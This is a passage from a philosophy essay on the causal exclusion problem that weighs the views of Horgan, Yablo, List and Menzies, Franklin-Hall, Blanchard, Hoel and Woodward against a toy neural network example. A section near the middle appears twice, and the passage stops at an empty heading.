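5. People who haven't noticed the setting assume that a property is either a cause or not a cause, with no qualification, and conclude that mental properties are not causes at all.
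6. If they resist this conclusion, they can see only two ways for a mental property to be a cause. It could add a force of its own, which closure rules out, or it could overdetermine the effect, which would need a separate route.
7. Neither option is believable, so exclusion looks unavoidable.

Each step is natural to take, and the result resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outward on one line and inward on the other. One line looks longer, even after you have measured both. Similarly, someone could be convinced that causal claims have a level-parameter and still find the exclusion argument persuasive. Its persuasiveness would then be poor evidence that it is sound.

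A weakness of the comparison is that anyone can check the two lines with a ruler, but nobody has a comparable instrument for causation. Kim could say that his critics are the ones under an illusion, because talking about beliefs as causes is so useful that people can't stop doing it. Even a good explanation of why an argument seems right doesn't show that the argument is wrong, so Horgan needs separate evidence for the level-parameter.

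He gives a parallel explanation of doubts about free will. In ordinary life, people say that someone acted freely if nobody forced them. But when philosophers ask whether anyone could be free in a deterministic world, asking the question raises the standard for "free" to its strictest setting, where the correct answer is no. People then mistakenly conclude that their ordinary judgments were wrong too. The parallel is imperfect because standards of freedom run from lax to strict and levels of description don't, so there is no reason to regard the level of physics as the most demanding standard for causes.

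### Horgan's evidence, and an experiment

In *Philosophy and Science Dialogue*, a 2018 dialogue with the neuroscientist Thalia Wheatley, Horgan describes philosophy as a broadly empirical discipline. He treats people's intuitions about how to use a concept properly as data that a theory of the concept has to explain.

The simplest evidence for Horgan's view comes from ordinary judgments. People routinely say that someone did something because of what they believed or wanted, and they don't withdraw the claim when they learn that neurons were also involved. The evidence people expect for such claims also supports the view. A detective trying to show that a suspect acted out of jealousy looks for letters and witnesses. Nobody expects the detective to show that the suspect's brain violated the laws of physics, or that jealousy is identical to some neural property. If calling jealousy a cause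 required either of these, careful people would sometimes check for it.

We also know from science that physics may well be closed and that many high-level properties have more than one realizer. If the concept of a cause worked as claim 5 implies, a huge number of our causal claims would then be false, including well-supported ones in biology. It would be surprising if people had developed such a concept and then applied it wrongly almost every time.

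Finally, people look for causes so that they can explain what happened and predict or change what will happen. Knowing what the guest believes about the beer serves all these purposes whether or not physics is closed, so a stricter concept of causation would have no advantage. Horgan similarly argues that building a requirement that nobody could detect into the experience of acting freely would have had no evolutionary advantage.

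Horgan describes his case about free agency as strong but not a proof, and the same seems true of his argument here. He also admits that, although he uses people's judgments as evidence, he must reject one of them as a mistake by people who understand the concept. This is the judgment that a sufficient physical cause leaves a mental property with no causal role. He has to explain how the mistake comes about, or he would just be picking the judgments that suit his theory.

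In *Experiments on causal exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021) tested how common this mistaken judgment is among people who are not philosophers. Participants read about an invented plant, the yorgi, which causes small tears in the arteries of lizards that eat it. In one version, all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules that crack the artery walls. In another, some yorgis consist of pointed beta-molecules instead, which cause the same harm by scratching. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and falls ill. Other participants read a similar story about a rock. The researchers avoided examples about minds because many people may not believe that minds are physical.

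In the first experiment, 68 participants chose whether the plant caused the illness because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. Most chose the molecules when all yorgis were alike, but only about half did when there were two kinds of yorgi. Kim's view implies the opposite, that being a yorgi should look less like a cause when there are two kinds.

In a second experiment, 322 participants could say that both answers were true, and most did. The percentages below are for those who read about two kinds of yorgi or rock and agreed that each was nothing more than its molecules or particles.

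| Wording of the question | Both are true | Only the kind | Only the molecules or particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "made the difference to" | 54.8% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| "caused" | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| "physically produced" | 77.4% | 9.7% | 12.9% |

The last row is especially awkward for Kim, who thinks of causation as production. If exclusion were part of the ordinary idea of production, this wording should have made people more inclined to name the molecules as the cause.

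These results support Horgan's claim that exclusion is not part of the ordinary concept. They fit his explanation of the mistake less well, because few participants seem to have made it. He can answer that nobody had put Kim's argument to them or asked whether physics left room for other causes, and on his account such questions lead people into the mistake. Someone could test this by giving people the argument first.

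The experiment also doesn't show that people have a level-parameter in mind. Participants who said that both answers were true may have judged each one at its own level, as Horgan would expect, but they may equally have thought, with Bennett, that the illness had two causes that don't compete. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need cases in which people accept causes from two levels separately but refuse to list them together.

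### Do the levels have to be real?

Bregant (2003), in *The Problem of Causal Exclusion and Horgan's Causal Compatibilism*, raises a dilemma from Kim against Horgan. If mental properties have causal powers, they threaten to violate closure, and if they don't, epiphenomenalism is true.

Horgan replies that the dilemma leaves out the level-parameter. Mental properties have causal powers in a psychological context, which means only that they belong to the right pattern of dependence there. They don't move anything that physical forces would not have moved, so the physical domain remains causally closed. Mental properties still make a difference to behavior, because the guest would have walked somewhere else if they had held a different belief.

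Kim can accept all of this and still be dissatisfied, because if causes have to produce their effects, a pattern of dependence isn't enough at any level. He and Horgan disagree about what causation is, and adding a level-parameter doesn't settle that. Horgan's view depends mostly on his first idea, that relevance consists in patterns of dependence.

Another difficulty is that Horgan calls levels "descriptive/ontological", which doesn't distinguish levels of vocabulary from levels of properties in the world. If a level were only a vocabulary, a reductionist could agree that the same cause has one description in psychology and another in physics, just as Billy's throw may also be the throw that Suzy saw. But claim 4 says that the properties themselves are different, so Horgan needs higher-level properties in the world as well as higher-level words.

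He can point out that the patterns exist whether or not anyone describes them. The guest would have gone to the balcony if they had believed the beer was there, even if nobody had invented the word "belief". And if a belief can have many different realizers, the pattern that covers all of them isn't a pattern in any one neural property. This is a good reason to think the levels differ in more than vocabulary, but it relies on multiple realization.

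In the dialogue, Wheatley questions that reliance. She says that whether a mental state has several realizers depends on how abstractly we describe it, and that neuroscientific data don't yet show multiple realization when we look at specific brain states in high resolution. She may be right about brains, but the same doubt doesn't arise for the small network, because we can read the two realizers of B1 = 0 from its weights.

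Even someone who accepts high-level causes in general might think that minds are a special case. When a ball breaks a window, it's easy to see how the ball's motion consists in the motion of its parts, and the ball doesn't seem mysterious as a cause. It's much harder to see how a feeling consists in anything that neurons do. Horgan's account treats psychology like any other level, so it can explain why a sufficient physical cause doesn't by itself exclude a mental one. But it doesn't explain how physical processes give rise to feelings, so it doesn't resolve this doubt about minds.

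### Can a claim about a word settle what causes what?

Some people will suspect that Horgan hasn't addressed the exclusion problem, because the problem is about what happens in the world and his answer is a theory about the word "cause". On this objection, studying how people use "cause" can't tell us what causes what, just as studying how people use "poisonous" can't tell us whether a berry is poisonous.

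Horgan can reply that to tell whether the berry is poisonous, we need to know what it takes for something to be poisonous and then find out whether the berry meets that standard. His theory of the word "cause" gives only the standard for being a cause. Whether something meets it depends on which patterns of dependence actually exist, and calling B1 a cause won't make it one if the network's answers don't depend on it. Kim's argument also uses a premise about what it takes to be a cause, so he can't object in principle to Horgan setting such a standard.

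Wheatley makes a similar complaint about free will. She thinks people ordinarily mean the freedom to choose otherwise in the moment, and that compatibilists like Horgan use the same name for something else. Horgan has a better defense for causation, since most participants in the yorgi experiment were already willing to accept both causes. But Kim could let Horgan have the word "cause" and still ask whether the thought produces the movement, in whatever sense the neurons do. If it doesn't, some people will feel they have lost what they cared about, while others will be satisfied that they would have acted differently if they had thought differently.

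Claims that mix levels raise a more specific difficulty. People often say that a thought made somebody's heart race or that learning a language changed someone's brain, where the cause belongs to one level and the effect to another. If the level-parameter picks out one level at a time, it's unclear which setting would make such a claim true. The same question arises for the claim that B1 = 0 caused Y to be 0.01. Horgan could say that B1 = 0 caused the answer "no" and leave the number to the low-level account, but he would then be close to the autonomists, who give the answer and the number separate causes. He could instead allow a setting that covers two levels, but he would then have to explain why M and P aren't both causes at that setting, and the question about overdetermination would return.

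Horgan also treats the levels as equals. For the network's answer to (1,0,0,0), both h1 = 1 and B1 = 0 count as causes, each at its own setting, and which one we mention depends only on our interests. Yet the network would still have answered "no" if h1 had been 0 and h2 had been 1. This fact doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and some philosophers think it makes B1 = 0 the better candidate for the cause.

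## Views on which the high-level cause can be the better one

In 1992, Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and at no other color. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet patch, and Yablo asked which property of the patch caused the pecking. The natural answer is that it was red, because the pigeon would have pecked just as readily at a crimson patch. Being scarlet was also enough for a peck, but it specifies a shade of red, and the shade made no difference.

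Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring about the effect and nothing more. "The patch was colored" includes too little, since a blue patch is colored and the pigeon ignores it. "The patch was scarlet" includes too much, since the pigeon also pecks at patches that are red but not scarlet. Philosophers therefore say that being red "screens off" being scarlet.

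The pattern (1,0) in h1 and h2 is related to B1 = 0 much as scarlet is related to red. A patch can't be scarlet without being red, but it can be red without being scarlet. Likewise, B1 must be 0 when the pattern is (1,0), but it can also be 0 when the pattern is (0,1). If proportional causes are better, B1 = 0 looks like a better cause of the network's "no" than (1,0) is. This wouldn't depend on the interests of the person asking, as it would on Horgan's view.

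*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes three senses in which the high-level cause might be better. Some philosophers think the patch's being scarlet did not cause the pecking at all. Others think it did, but that citing it gives a worse explanation. A third group thinks the claim that scarlet caused the pecking is true and explanatory, but odd to say. Only the first view would reverse Kim's conclusion, so that the high-level cause excludes the low-level one.

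### When the high-level cause excludes the low-level one

Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that this reversal can really happen. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, define a cause as something that makes the difference to its effect. F makes the difference to E if both of these statements are true:

- If F were to occur, E would occur.
- If F were not to occur, E would not occur.

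We evaluate the statements in the nearest possible situations, those that differ least from what actually happened. These can include small variations on the actual situation as well as the actual situation itself. If only the actual situation counted, "if F were to occur, E would occur" would be true of any two events that both happened.

They apply the definition to Jackson and Pettit's flask of boiling water. The boiling made the difference to whether the flask cracked, because the flask would have stayed intact without it. The exact state of the molecules didn't, because the water would still have boiled and cracked the flask if one molecule had moved slightly differently.

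If causes are difference-makers, the exclusion principle is false. The molecular state was sufficient for the cracking, yet the cracking had a distinct cause, the boiling, and this was not a case of overdetermination, as when two assassins each fire a fatal shot. Completeness is unaffected, because it requires only that something at the low level be sufficient for the effect, and on this view a sufficient condition need not be a cause. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is trivially sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference, because he would not have become pregnant without it.

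One can also formulate an exclusion principle that is only about difference-makers. It states that if a low-level event makes the difference to an effect, no high-level event does so too. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2008), List and Menzies call the truth of the exclusion principle "a contingent matter", meaning that it depends on the facts of the case. There are three possibilities:

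- If the effect would survive a small change in how the high-level cause is realized, only the high-level cause makes the difference. List and Menzies call such a relationship realization-insensitive, and they call the result "downwards exclusion".
- If any small change in the realizer would also remove the high-level cause and the effect, both make the difference, and the principle is false.
- If some nearby realizer of the high-level cause would have failed to produce the effect, the high-level cause doesn't make the difference, though the actual realizer may.

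List and Menzies use this to defend free will. The neuroscientist Sam Harris has written that events in his brain chose coffee over tea for him, and that he only witnessed the choice. List and Menzies can agree that those events were sufficient for the choice. But Harris would presumably still have taken the coffee if his intention had had a slightly different neural basis, and he would not have taken it without the intention. The intention, rather than the exact brain state, would then be the cause.

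Kim would object that this shows only which event the effect depends on, not which event produced it. List and Menzies don't claim to refute exclusion for causes that produce their effects. They argue that difference-making fits science better than production does. When a controlled experiment shows that changing one thing changes another, scientists take this as evidence of causation. If causation also required the first thing to produce the second, they would be assuming something the experiment hadn't shown.

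A defender of exclusion could also avoid the word "cause" and say that the sufficient low-level state leaves the high-level event with nothing to contribute. Showing that the low-level state isn't a difference-maker doesn't answer this version, as the survey on proportionality points out. The difference-making definition is also incomplete as an account of causation. If Suzy's throw breaks a window that Billy would otherwise have broken, her throw is a cause even though it made no difference to whether the window broke. List and Menzies set such cases aside.

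### Which alternative to (1,0) is nearest?

The small network outputs "no" for the input (1,0,0,0), where the first pair differs and the second matches. Whether (1,0) or B1 = 0 made the difference depends on what would have happened without each of them, with the second pair unchanged. If h1 and h2 had not been (1,0), they might have been (0,0), which would have changed the output to "yes", or (0,1), which would have left it at "no". The definition requires us to use the nearest alternative, and there are several reasonable ways to choose it.

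| How we measure nearness | Nearest alternatives to (1,0), with the answer | Does (1,0) make the difference? | Does B1 = 0 make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the number of input digits changed | (0,0) "yes" | Yes | Yes |
| All other first pairs are equally near | (0,0) "yes"; (0,1) "no" | No | Yes |
| By the number of activations changed, from outside if necessary | (0,0) "yes"; (1,1) "no" | No | No |

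If we measure distance by the number of changed digits, the nearest alternatives to (1,0) are the matching pairs (0,0) and (1,1), because reaching (0,1) requires changing both digits. The answer is "yes" for both matching pairs, so the low-level pattern and B1 = 0 then both make the difference.

If we instead treat all other first pairs as equally near, the alternatives include (0,1), which also realizes B1 = 0. The answer would still be "no" with (0,1), so B1 = 0 excludes (1,0) as a cause. Yablo's pigeon example suggests the same result.

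If we count changed activations, including ones that no input could produce, we can also set h2 to 1 while h1 stays at 1. The mapping then gives B1 the value 1, but the answer is still "no", as it was when we applied Bennett's test, so neither candidate passes.

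## Views on which the high-level cause can be the better one

In 1992, Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and at no other color. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet patch, and Yablo asked which property of the patch caused the pecking. The natural answer is that the patch was red, because the pigeon would have pecked just as readily at crimson. The patch's being scarlet was also enough for a peck, but it includes a specific shade, which made no difference.

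Yablo holds that causes should be proportional to their effects: they should include enough to bring about the effect and nothing more. When a pigeon trained to peck only at red pecks at a scarlet patch, "the patch was colored" includes too little, since the pigeon would ignore a blue patch, which is also colored. "The patch was scarlet" includes too much, since the pigeon would still peck at a patch that was red but not scarlet. Philosophers therefore say that being red "screens off" being scarlet.

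A patch can't be scarlet without being red, but it can be red without being scarlet. Similarly, h1 and h2 can't have the pattern (1,0) without B1 being 0, but B1 can also be 0 when the pattern is (0,1). If proportional causes are better, B1 = 0 looks like a better cause of the network's "no" than (1,0) is. This wouldn't depend on the interests of the person asking, whereas on Horgan's view it would.

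*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes three senses in which the high-level cause might be better. Some philosophers think that the patch's being scarlet did not cause the pecking at all. Others think that it did, but that citing it gives a worse explanation. Still others think that "scarlet" is true and explains the pecking, but is an odd thing to say. Only the first view would reverse Kim's conclusion, so that the high-level cause excludes the low-level one.

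### When the high-level cause excludes the low-level one

Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that this reversal can really happen. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, define a cause as something that makes the difference to its effect. F makes the difference to E if both of these statements are true:

- If F were to occur, E would occur.
- If F were not to occur, E would not occur.

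We evaluate the statements by looking at the nearest possible situations, those that differ least from what actually happened. These can include small variations on the actual situation as well as the situation itself. If only the actual situation counted, "if F were to occur, E would occur" would be true of any two events that both happened.

List and Menzies say that whether a mental state makes the difference to an action is an empirical question. We can calculate every answer for the network, but this still doesn't settle which row to use. Someone who wants to know which small edits to the input would change the answer has reason to count digits, while someone asking whether the network responds to matching as such has reason to treat the pairs alike. So the interests of the person asking do matter, as Horgan says, but here they determine which alternatives count, not which level we are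 discussing.

### From scarlet to almost anything

The pigeon example has a similar problem. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that proportionality can't pick out the right level, because people can choose the variables to suit the level they prefer. She is criticizing James Woodward, who holds that a cause is, roughly, something one could change in order to change the effect. Woodward understands proportionality as a match between variables, in which each value of the cause should go with a different value of the effect.

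"Red or not red" matches "peck or don't peck" in this way, but "scarlet or not scarlet" doesn't, because the pigeon also pecks at crimson. However, a variable whose only two values are scarlet and cyan matches perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan. Franklin-Hall points out that one can always construct a low-level variable like this by pairing what actually happened, described in as much detail as one likes, with some detailed alternative in which the effect is absent. In the network, a variable with the values (1,0) and (0,0) matches the answers "no" and "yes".

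One remedy is to require the variable to cover everything that could have led to the effect or to its absence. This rules out the scarlet-cyan variable, which omits green and crimson, but it also makes good explanations worse. Franklin-Hall supposes that the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The cause would then have to be that the patch was red, or someone fed the pigeon, tickled it or stimulated its brain, which is a much worse explanation than "the patch was red". Similarly, an ecologist who explains a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes would instead have to say that there was an increase in foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

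Another possible requirement is stability, meaning that the relationship between cause and effect should hold under as many background conditions as possible. The long list is not very stable as it stands, because red patches make the pigeon peck only if there is light, food may do so only if enough air circulates, and the list as a whole depends on both. But one can include these conditions in the cause, so that it becomes "the patch was red and the light was on, or someone offered food and the air was circulating", and so on. This expanded cause is perfectly stable, covers every possibility and matches the effect exactly, but it also amounts to saying that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks. The corresponding cause for the network is that the input was one of the eight that get a "no".

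Franklin-Hall concludes that we need a further limit on which variables are acceptable. One option is to accept only natural properties, ones that mark real divisions in the world, but it's unclear how to tell which properties these are. Another is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. This would favor psychological causes, because we can often change someone's behavior by talking to them but not by adjusting their neurons. It wouldn't favor B1, because researchers can set single activations in a network directly.

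### Blanchard's answer

Thomas Blanchard, who also worked on the yorgi experiment, thinks we can solve the problem without a list of natural properties. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (2020) starts from his view that the purpose of explanations is to identify changes that would have prevented what happened.

"Red rather than not red" contains all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and more. Someone who knows it can work out that a cyan patch would have prevented the pecking, and also that a green one would have and a crimson one would not.

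The long list also adds something, but it loses information about what would have prevented the pecking. Someone who knows only that either the patch was red or someone fed or tickled the pigeon can't tell whether changing the color would have stopped the pigeon from pecking, because it would have pecked anyway if someone was tickling it.

The two cases differ because colors exclude one another. A patch that is cyan can't also be scarlet, so changing it to cyan rules out every shade of red. Redness and tickling are independent, so removing one does not rule out the other. Blanchard therefore values covering more possibilities only if the added ones exclude those already covered. He also objects to the list because it wrongly suggests that stopping the tickling might have prevented the pecking, when nobody was tickling the pigeon.

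In another of his examples, Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 meters per second and breaks a window that any speed above 3 would have broken. "She threw it faster than 3 meters per second" is better than the exact speed, because speeds exclude one another. Adding "or a bomb went off" makes the description worse, because the bomb is an independent possibility and there was no bomb.

This is a good answer for the pigeon and the window, and it also makes B1 a better explanation than the variable with the values (1,0) and (0,0). But it doesn't stop at B1. Compare these explanations of the network's "no":

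- The first pair differed and the second matched, rather than both matching.
- Exactly one pair differed, rather than both or neither.

"Exactly one pair differed" also covers the cases where only the second pair differs and where both do. These cases exclude the ones already covered, just as one color excludes another, so it's the better explanation by Blanchard's standard. It may well be a good one, since someone who knows it can work out how to change the answer by changing whether either pair matches. However, it no longer gives any information about B1 in particular. A researcher who wants to know whether the network compares the first pair as a separate step can't find out by looking for the most proportional cause of the output.

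Ordinary examples also count against treating proportionality as a condition for being a cause. The survey mentions the claim that Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Other poisons would also have killed him, so hemlock is more specific than necessary, but it would be strange to deny that drinking it caused his death. Woodward has since weakened his view, and now says that proportionality permits less detailed variables but doesn't require them. He adds the idea of conditional irrelevance, which means that we can ignore low-level details if they make no further difference once the high-level variable is fixed.

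### Keeping both causes by stating the alternative

The scarlet-cyan variable is a problem for anyone who wants to use proportionality to choose between levels, but it helps someone who wants to keep the causes at both. Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Contrastive mental causation*, argues that downwards exclusion conflicts with the closure of physics, which physicalists accept. If mental properties made their physical realizers powerless, it would be hard to see how every physical effect could still have a physical cause.

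List and Menzies can reply that closure requires only a sufficient physical condition for every physical event, and that they accept this. Whether this reply is enough depends on why someone believes in closure. Someone who thinks physicists have found the causes of physical events, not just conditions that guarantee them, will side with Sinnott-Armstrong.

His own proposal is that something causes an effect in contrast with some alternative, which philosophers call a foil. The cause and its foil don't have to cover every possibility, so "scarlet rather than cyan" is an acceptable contrast even though it leaves out green. On this view, a mental property and its physical realizer can both cause the same effect, because they cause it in contrast with different foils.

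Applied to the network, the proposal lets us state separately what the table of nearest alternatives forced us to choose between:

- B1 being 0 rather than 1 caused "no" rather than "yes".
- The pattern being (1,0) rather than (0,0) caused "no" rather than "yes".
- The pattern being (1,0) rather than (0,1) did not cause "no" rather than "yes".

All three are correct for inputs in which the second pair matches, and nobody has to decide which alternative is nearest. They are also compatible, so accepting one is no reason to deny the others.

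The proposal resembles Horgan's, except that a causal claim is incomplete without a foil rather than without a level. A foil is easier to state than a level. One can also contrast a thought with its absence even if the effect is a racing heart, so claims that mix levels look less problematic. A drawback is that B1 = 0 no longer has any general advantage over (1,0). People can still prefer B1 = 0 because its contrast covers more cases, but this is a reason to find it more informative, not to think that the activations did nothing.

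### Measuring the strength of a cause in bits

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to calculate which level is better. His theory of causal emergence scores each description of a system by how strongly its states determine one another. If a less detailed description scores higher than the detailed one, he says causation emerges at the higher level.

*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) uses a score called effective information. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its possible states with equal probability and observe the next state. Effective information is how much, on average, knowing the state we set reduces our uncertainty about the next one. It is measured in bits; one bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss.

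In Hoel's four-state example, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of 1/3 each, and state 4 always leads to itself. If we choose each starting state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing that the system started in 4 removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing that it started in 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely next states, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

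We now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single high-level state, A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A and B always leads to B. We choose each half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand and none afterwards. The score is 1 bit, higher than at the low level. Hoel compares this to the codes engineers use to send messages over noisy lines. The randomness among states 1, 2 and 3 is like noise on the line, and merging those states makes it harmless.

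In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Eberhardt and Lee criticize the theory, partly because it gives the states at each level equal probabilities. Choosing A half the time amounts to choosing 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and 4 half the time, but the low-level score came from choosing each state a quarter of the time, so the two scores come from different experiments. The high-level advantage disappears if we use the same probabilities at the low level as in the merged case.

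| | Low level, 1/4 each | Merged, 1/2 each | Low level, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next state | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.79 bits |
| Average uncertainty once we know the current state | 1.19 bits | 0 bits | 1/2 × 1.58 = 0.79 bits |
| Score | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The extra 0.19 bits came entirely from choosing state 4 more often. In general, if the probabilities match, merging states can lose information but cannot add any.

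If each level gets its own equal probabilities, as Hoel could propose, the result depends on how we list the low-level states. Suppose we adapt his measure to the small network and measure how much the first pair determines the answer when the second pair matches. If we choose the four possible first pairs equally often, the answer is "no" half the time and the score is 1 bit. B1 also scores 1 bit, so there is no emergence. If we instead choose equally often among the three patterns that inputs can produce in h1 and h2, the answer is "no" two-thirds of the time and the score is 0.92 bits, which is lower than B1's score even though the network is the same.

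Eberhardt and Lee also object that Hoel's theory can merge states with quite different effects, which makes an intervention on the merged state ambiguous. For example, total cholesterol combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind increases. Hoel's theory avoids the ambiguity only by giving every low-level state in the group equal weight. Eberhardt and Lee also show that merging states and then leaving out a variable can give a different high-level description from leaving out the variable first.

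### Does Hoel's revision answer the critics?

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of equal probabilities and replaces effective information with a score based on sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is high when the effect would be improbable without that cause. He also gives a more general version of the score, which adds the degree to which each state determines the next one to the degree to which different states lead to different results, then subtracts 1.

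This general version equals the old score divided by the largest score possible with that number of states. In the four-state example, the low level scores 0.81 out of a possible 2 bits, or 0.41, and the merged description scores 1 out of 1. If we use the probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 at the low level again, it scores 1 out of 2, or 0.5. The merged description still scores higher even when the probabilities match, so the revision does better here than the original theory.

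Hoel still gives the states at each level equal probabilities, because he thinks they should all count equally as possible interventions. That doesn't answer the objection that the choice of low-level states affects the score. He also discards merged descriptions that are inconsistent with how the underlying system changes over time. This should remove some of the ambiguous mergers, but the remaining cases probably still require averaging. The revised theory no longer picks a single best level but divides the causation among several, so the low level can keep a share.

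The remaining advantage of the merged description comes from a fairly modest change in what we have to predict. At the low level, the score depends on how well we can predict which of four states comes next. After merging, we only have to predict whether the next state is in A or B. State 1 guarantees that the next state will be in group A just as surely as A does, but it isn't necessary, because state 2 or 3 would have worked equally well, just as crimson would have for the pigeon.

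## The interventionist view, and the problem of changing one level without the other

Hoel scores a description by setting a system to one state after another and looking at what follows. James Woodward had already built a theory of causation, interventionism, on a similar idea, but it has no scores and doesn't look for a best level. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward says that X causes Y if, in some range of circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. "Regular" means that setting X to the same value always leads to the same value of Y, or at least to the same probabilities. X and Y have to be variables, so a nerve cell's membrane can't be a cause, but the voltage across it can.

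B1 meets this definition. When the second pair matches, changing B1 from 0 to 1 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Single activations can meet it too, since changing h1 from 1 to 0 on the input (1,0,0,0) has the same result. Nothing in the definition concerns forces, energy or the production Kim has in mind, so nobody needs to show that B1 does any "causal work" beyond what the activations do. Franklin-Hall notes that high-level features can satisfy the condition just as well as detailed physical ones. Woodward treats proportionality as a further merit of some causal claims, not as part of what makes them true.

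Horgan had trouble with claims that mix levels, such as the claim that a thought made somebody's heart race. Woodward has less trouble with them, because his account doesn't require cause and effect to be at the same level. One of his examples is the Hodgkin-Huxley model of how a nerve cell fires, in which the voltage across the whole membrane affects the ion channels, tiny gates that are parts of that membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a value they chose, and the channels responded as the model predicted. Similarly, moving a low-ranking monkey to a less competitive troop raises its rank, and its serotonin then rises.

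In the nerve cell, experimenters can set the cause and the effect separately. The clamp fixes the voltage whatever the channels are doing, and other techniques alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady. Woodward calls this independent fixability, and he uses it to decide whether two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect. Unlike the voltage and the channels, B1 and the activations that realize it can't be set independently, which creates a problem for the interventionist view.

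### When further detail makes no difference

Someone who heats a gas to a certain temperature doesn't choose a speed for each molecule. Similarly, an intervention on a high-level variable usually doesn't determine which lower-level state will realize the variable's new value. Woodward therefore requires all or almost all of a value's realizers to have the same effect. Total cholesterol fails this requirement because its two components affect the heart differently.

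Some variables in the small network fail it too. One is whether the first digit of the first pair is larger than the second. Suppose the first pair is (1,0), which makes this true, and the second pair matches. We can make it false by changing the first pair to (0,0), which changes the answer to "yes", or to (0,1), which leaves the answer at "no". Making the variable false therefore has no single effect on the answer.

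Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, develops this requirement into a test for when a high-level account can stand alone, which he calls conditional irrelevance. A set of low-level variables is conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given a high-level variable, if:

- some interventions on the low-level variables would change the effect;
- some interventions on the high-level variable would change the effect; and
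- once an intervention has fixed the high-level variable, further low-level changes that are compatible with its value make no difference to the effect.

For example, the pressure of a gas depends on the positions and speeds of its molecules. But if the volume and temperature stay the same, rearranging the molecules makes practically no difference to the pressure, so an engineer can ignore their individual positions and speeds.

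We can run the same test on the network with the input (1,0,0,0). If we replace the first two activations, (1,0), with (0,1), B1 is still 0 and the answer is still "no", because the second layer receives only the sum of the two. Once we know B1 and B2, it therefore makes no difference to the answer which of the two units was active.

Conditional irrelevance always concerns a particular effect. If the network had a second output indicating whether the first digit was larger, B1 would not be enough to predict both outputs. Similarly, temperature and pressure explain a lot about a gas, but explaining how much heat it takes to warm the gas requires quantum mechanics.

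Woodward claims less for high-level causes than List and Menzies do. He thinks conditional irrelevance makes it legitimate to cite temperature, but he doesn't claim that an explanation in terms of individual molecules would be worse if someone could give one. People prefer temperature largely because nobody can measure or calculate the motions of 10²³ molecules. But this shortcut works because of how gases behave, not because of human limitations.

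### Robertson's partial autonomy

In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) uses conditional irrelevance to explain why biologists can mostly ignore quantum mechanics, even though living things wouldn't exist if matter didn't obey it. She thinks only some low-level details matter. In her view, philosophers have wrongly assumed that a high-level fact is either completely independent of physics or only seems independent because people can't do the calculations.

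She states this with probabilities. Let A be the fact that a kettle boils, B the fact that the water is at 100°C, and b the exact motion of the water molecules. A is autonomous from b, given B, if both of these hold:

- P(A | b) > P(A), so the motion of the molecules is relevant to boiling.
- P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B), so it adds almost nothing once we know the temperature.

The second condition is only approximate because high-level regularities often have exceptions. Robertson imagines a pigeon that pecks at red targets unless the light has a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometers. The shade matters in that one case, but a background condition can exclude that wavelength. Autonomy is also partial because it belongs to particular facts and not to whole sciences. For example, evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate, but explaining how they navigate requires quantum mechanics.

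In the small network, the pattern (1,1), which no input produces, is an exception like Sophie's. Like (0,0), it counts as B1 = 1, but it gives the opposite answer when the second pair matches. We can handle the exception by adding the background condition that the activations came from a real input, or by changing the mapping so that B1 is 1 only when both activations are 0. Under the new mapping, (1,1) counts as B1 = 0, and it gives the same answers as (1,0) and (0,1) whether or not the second pair matches.

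The network also shows why it matters that Woodward's version uses interventions rather than probabilities. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, learning that the first pair is (1,0) leaves the probability of "no" at one half, because the two values in the second pair are as likely to match as to differ. Robertson's first condition therefore fails unless we hold the second pair fixed. Woodward's version avoids this problem because changing (1,0) to (0,0) changes the answer whatever the second pair is.

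Robertson points out that her kind of autonomy is compatible with reduction. The temperature of the water can make the details of molecular motion irrelevant even if physicists can derive everything about temperature from that motion. Conditional irrelevance therefore doesn't show that B1 is a cause distinct from the activations. A defender of exclusion can add that once h1 and h2 are fixed, B1 makes no further difference either, because it can't change.

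### Baumgartner's objection

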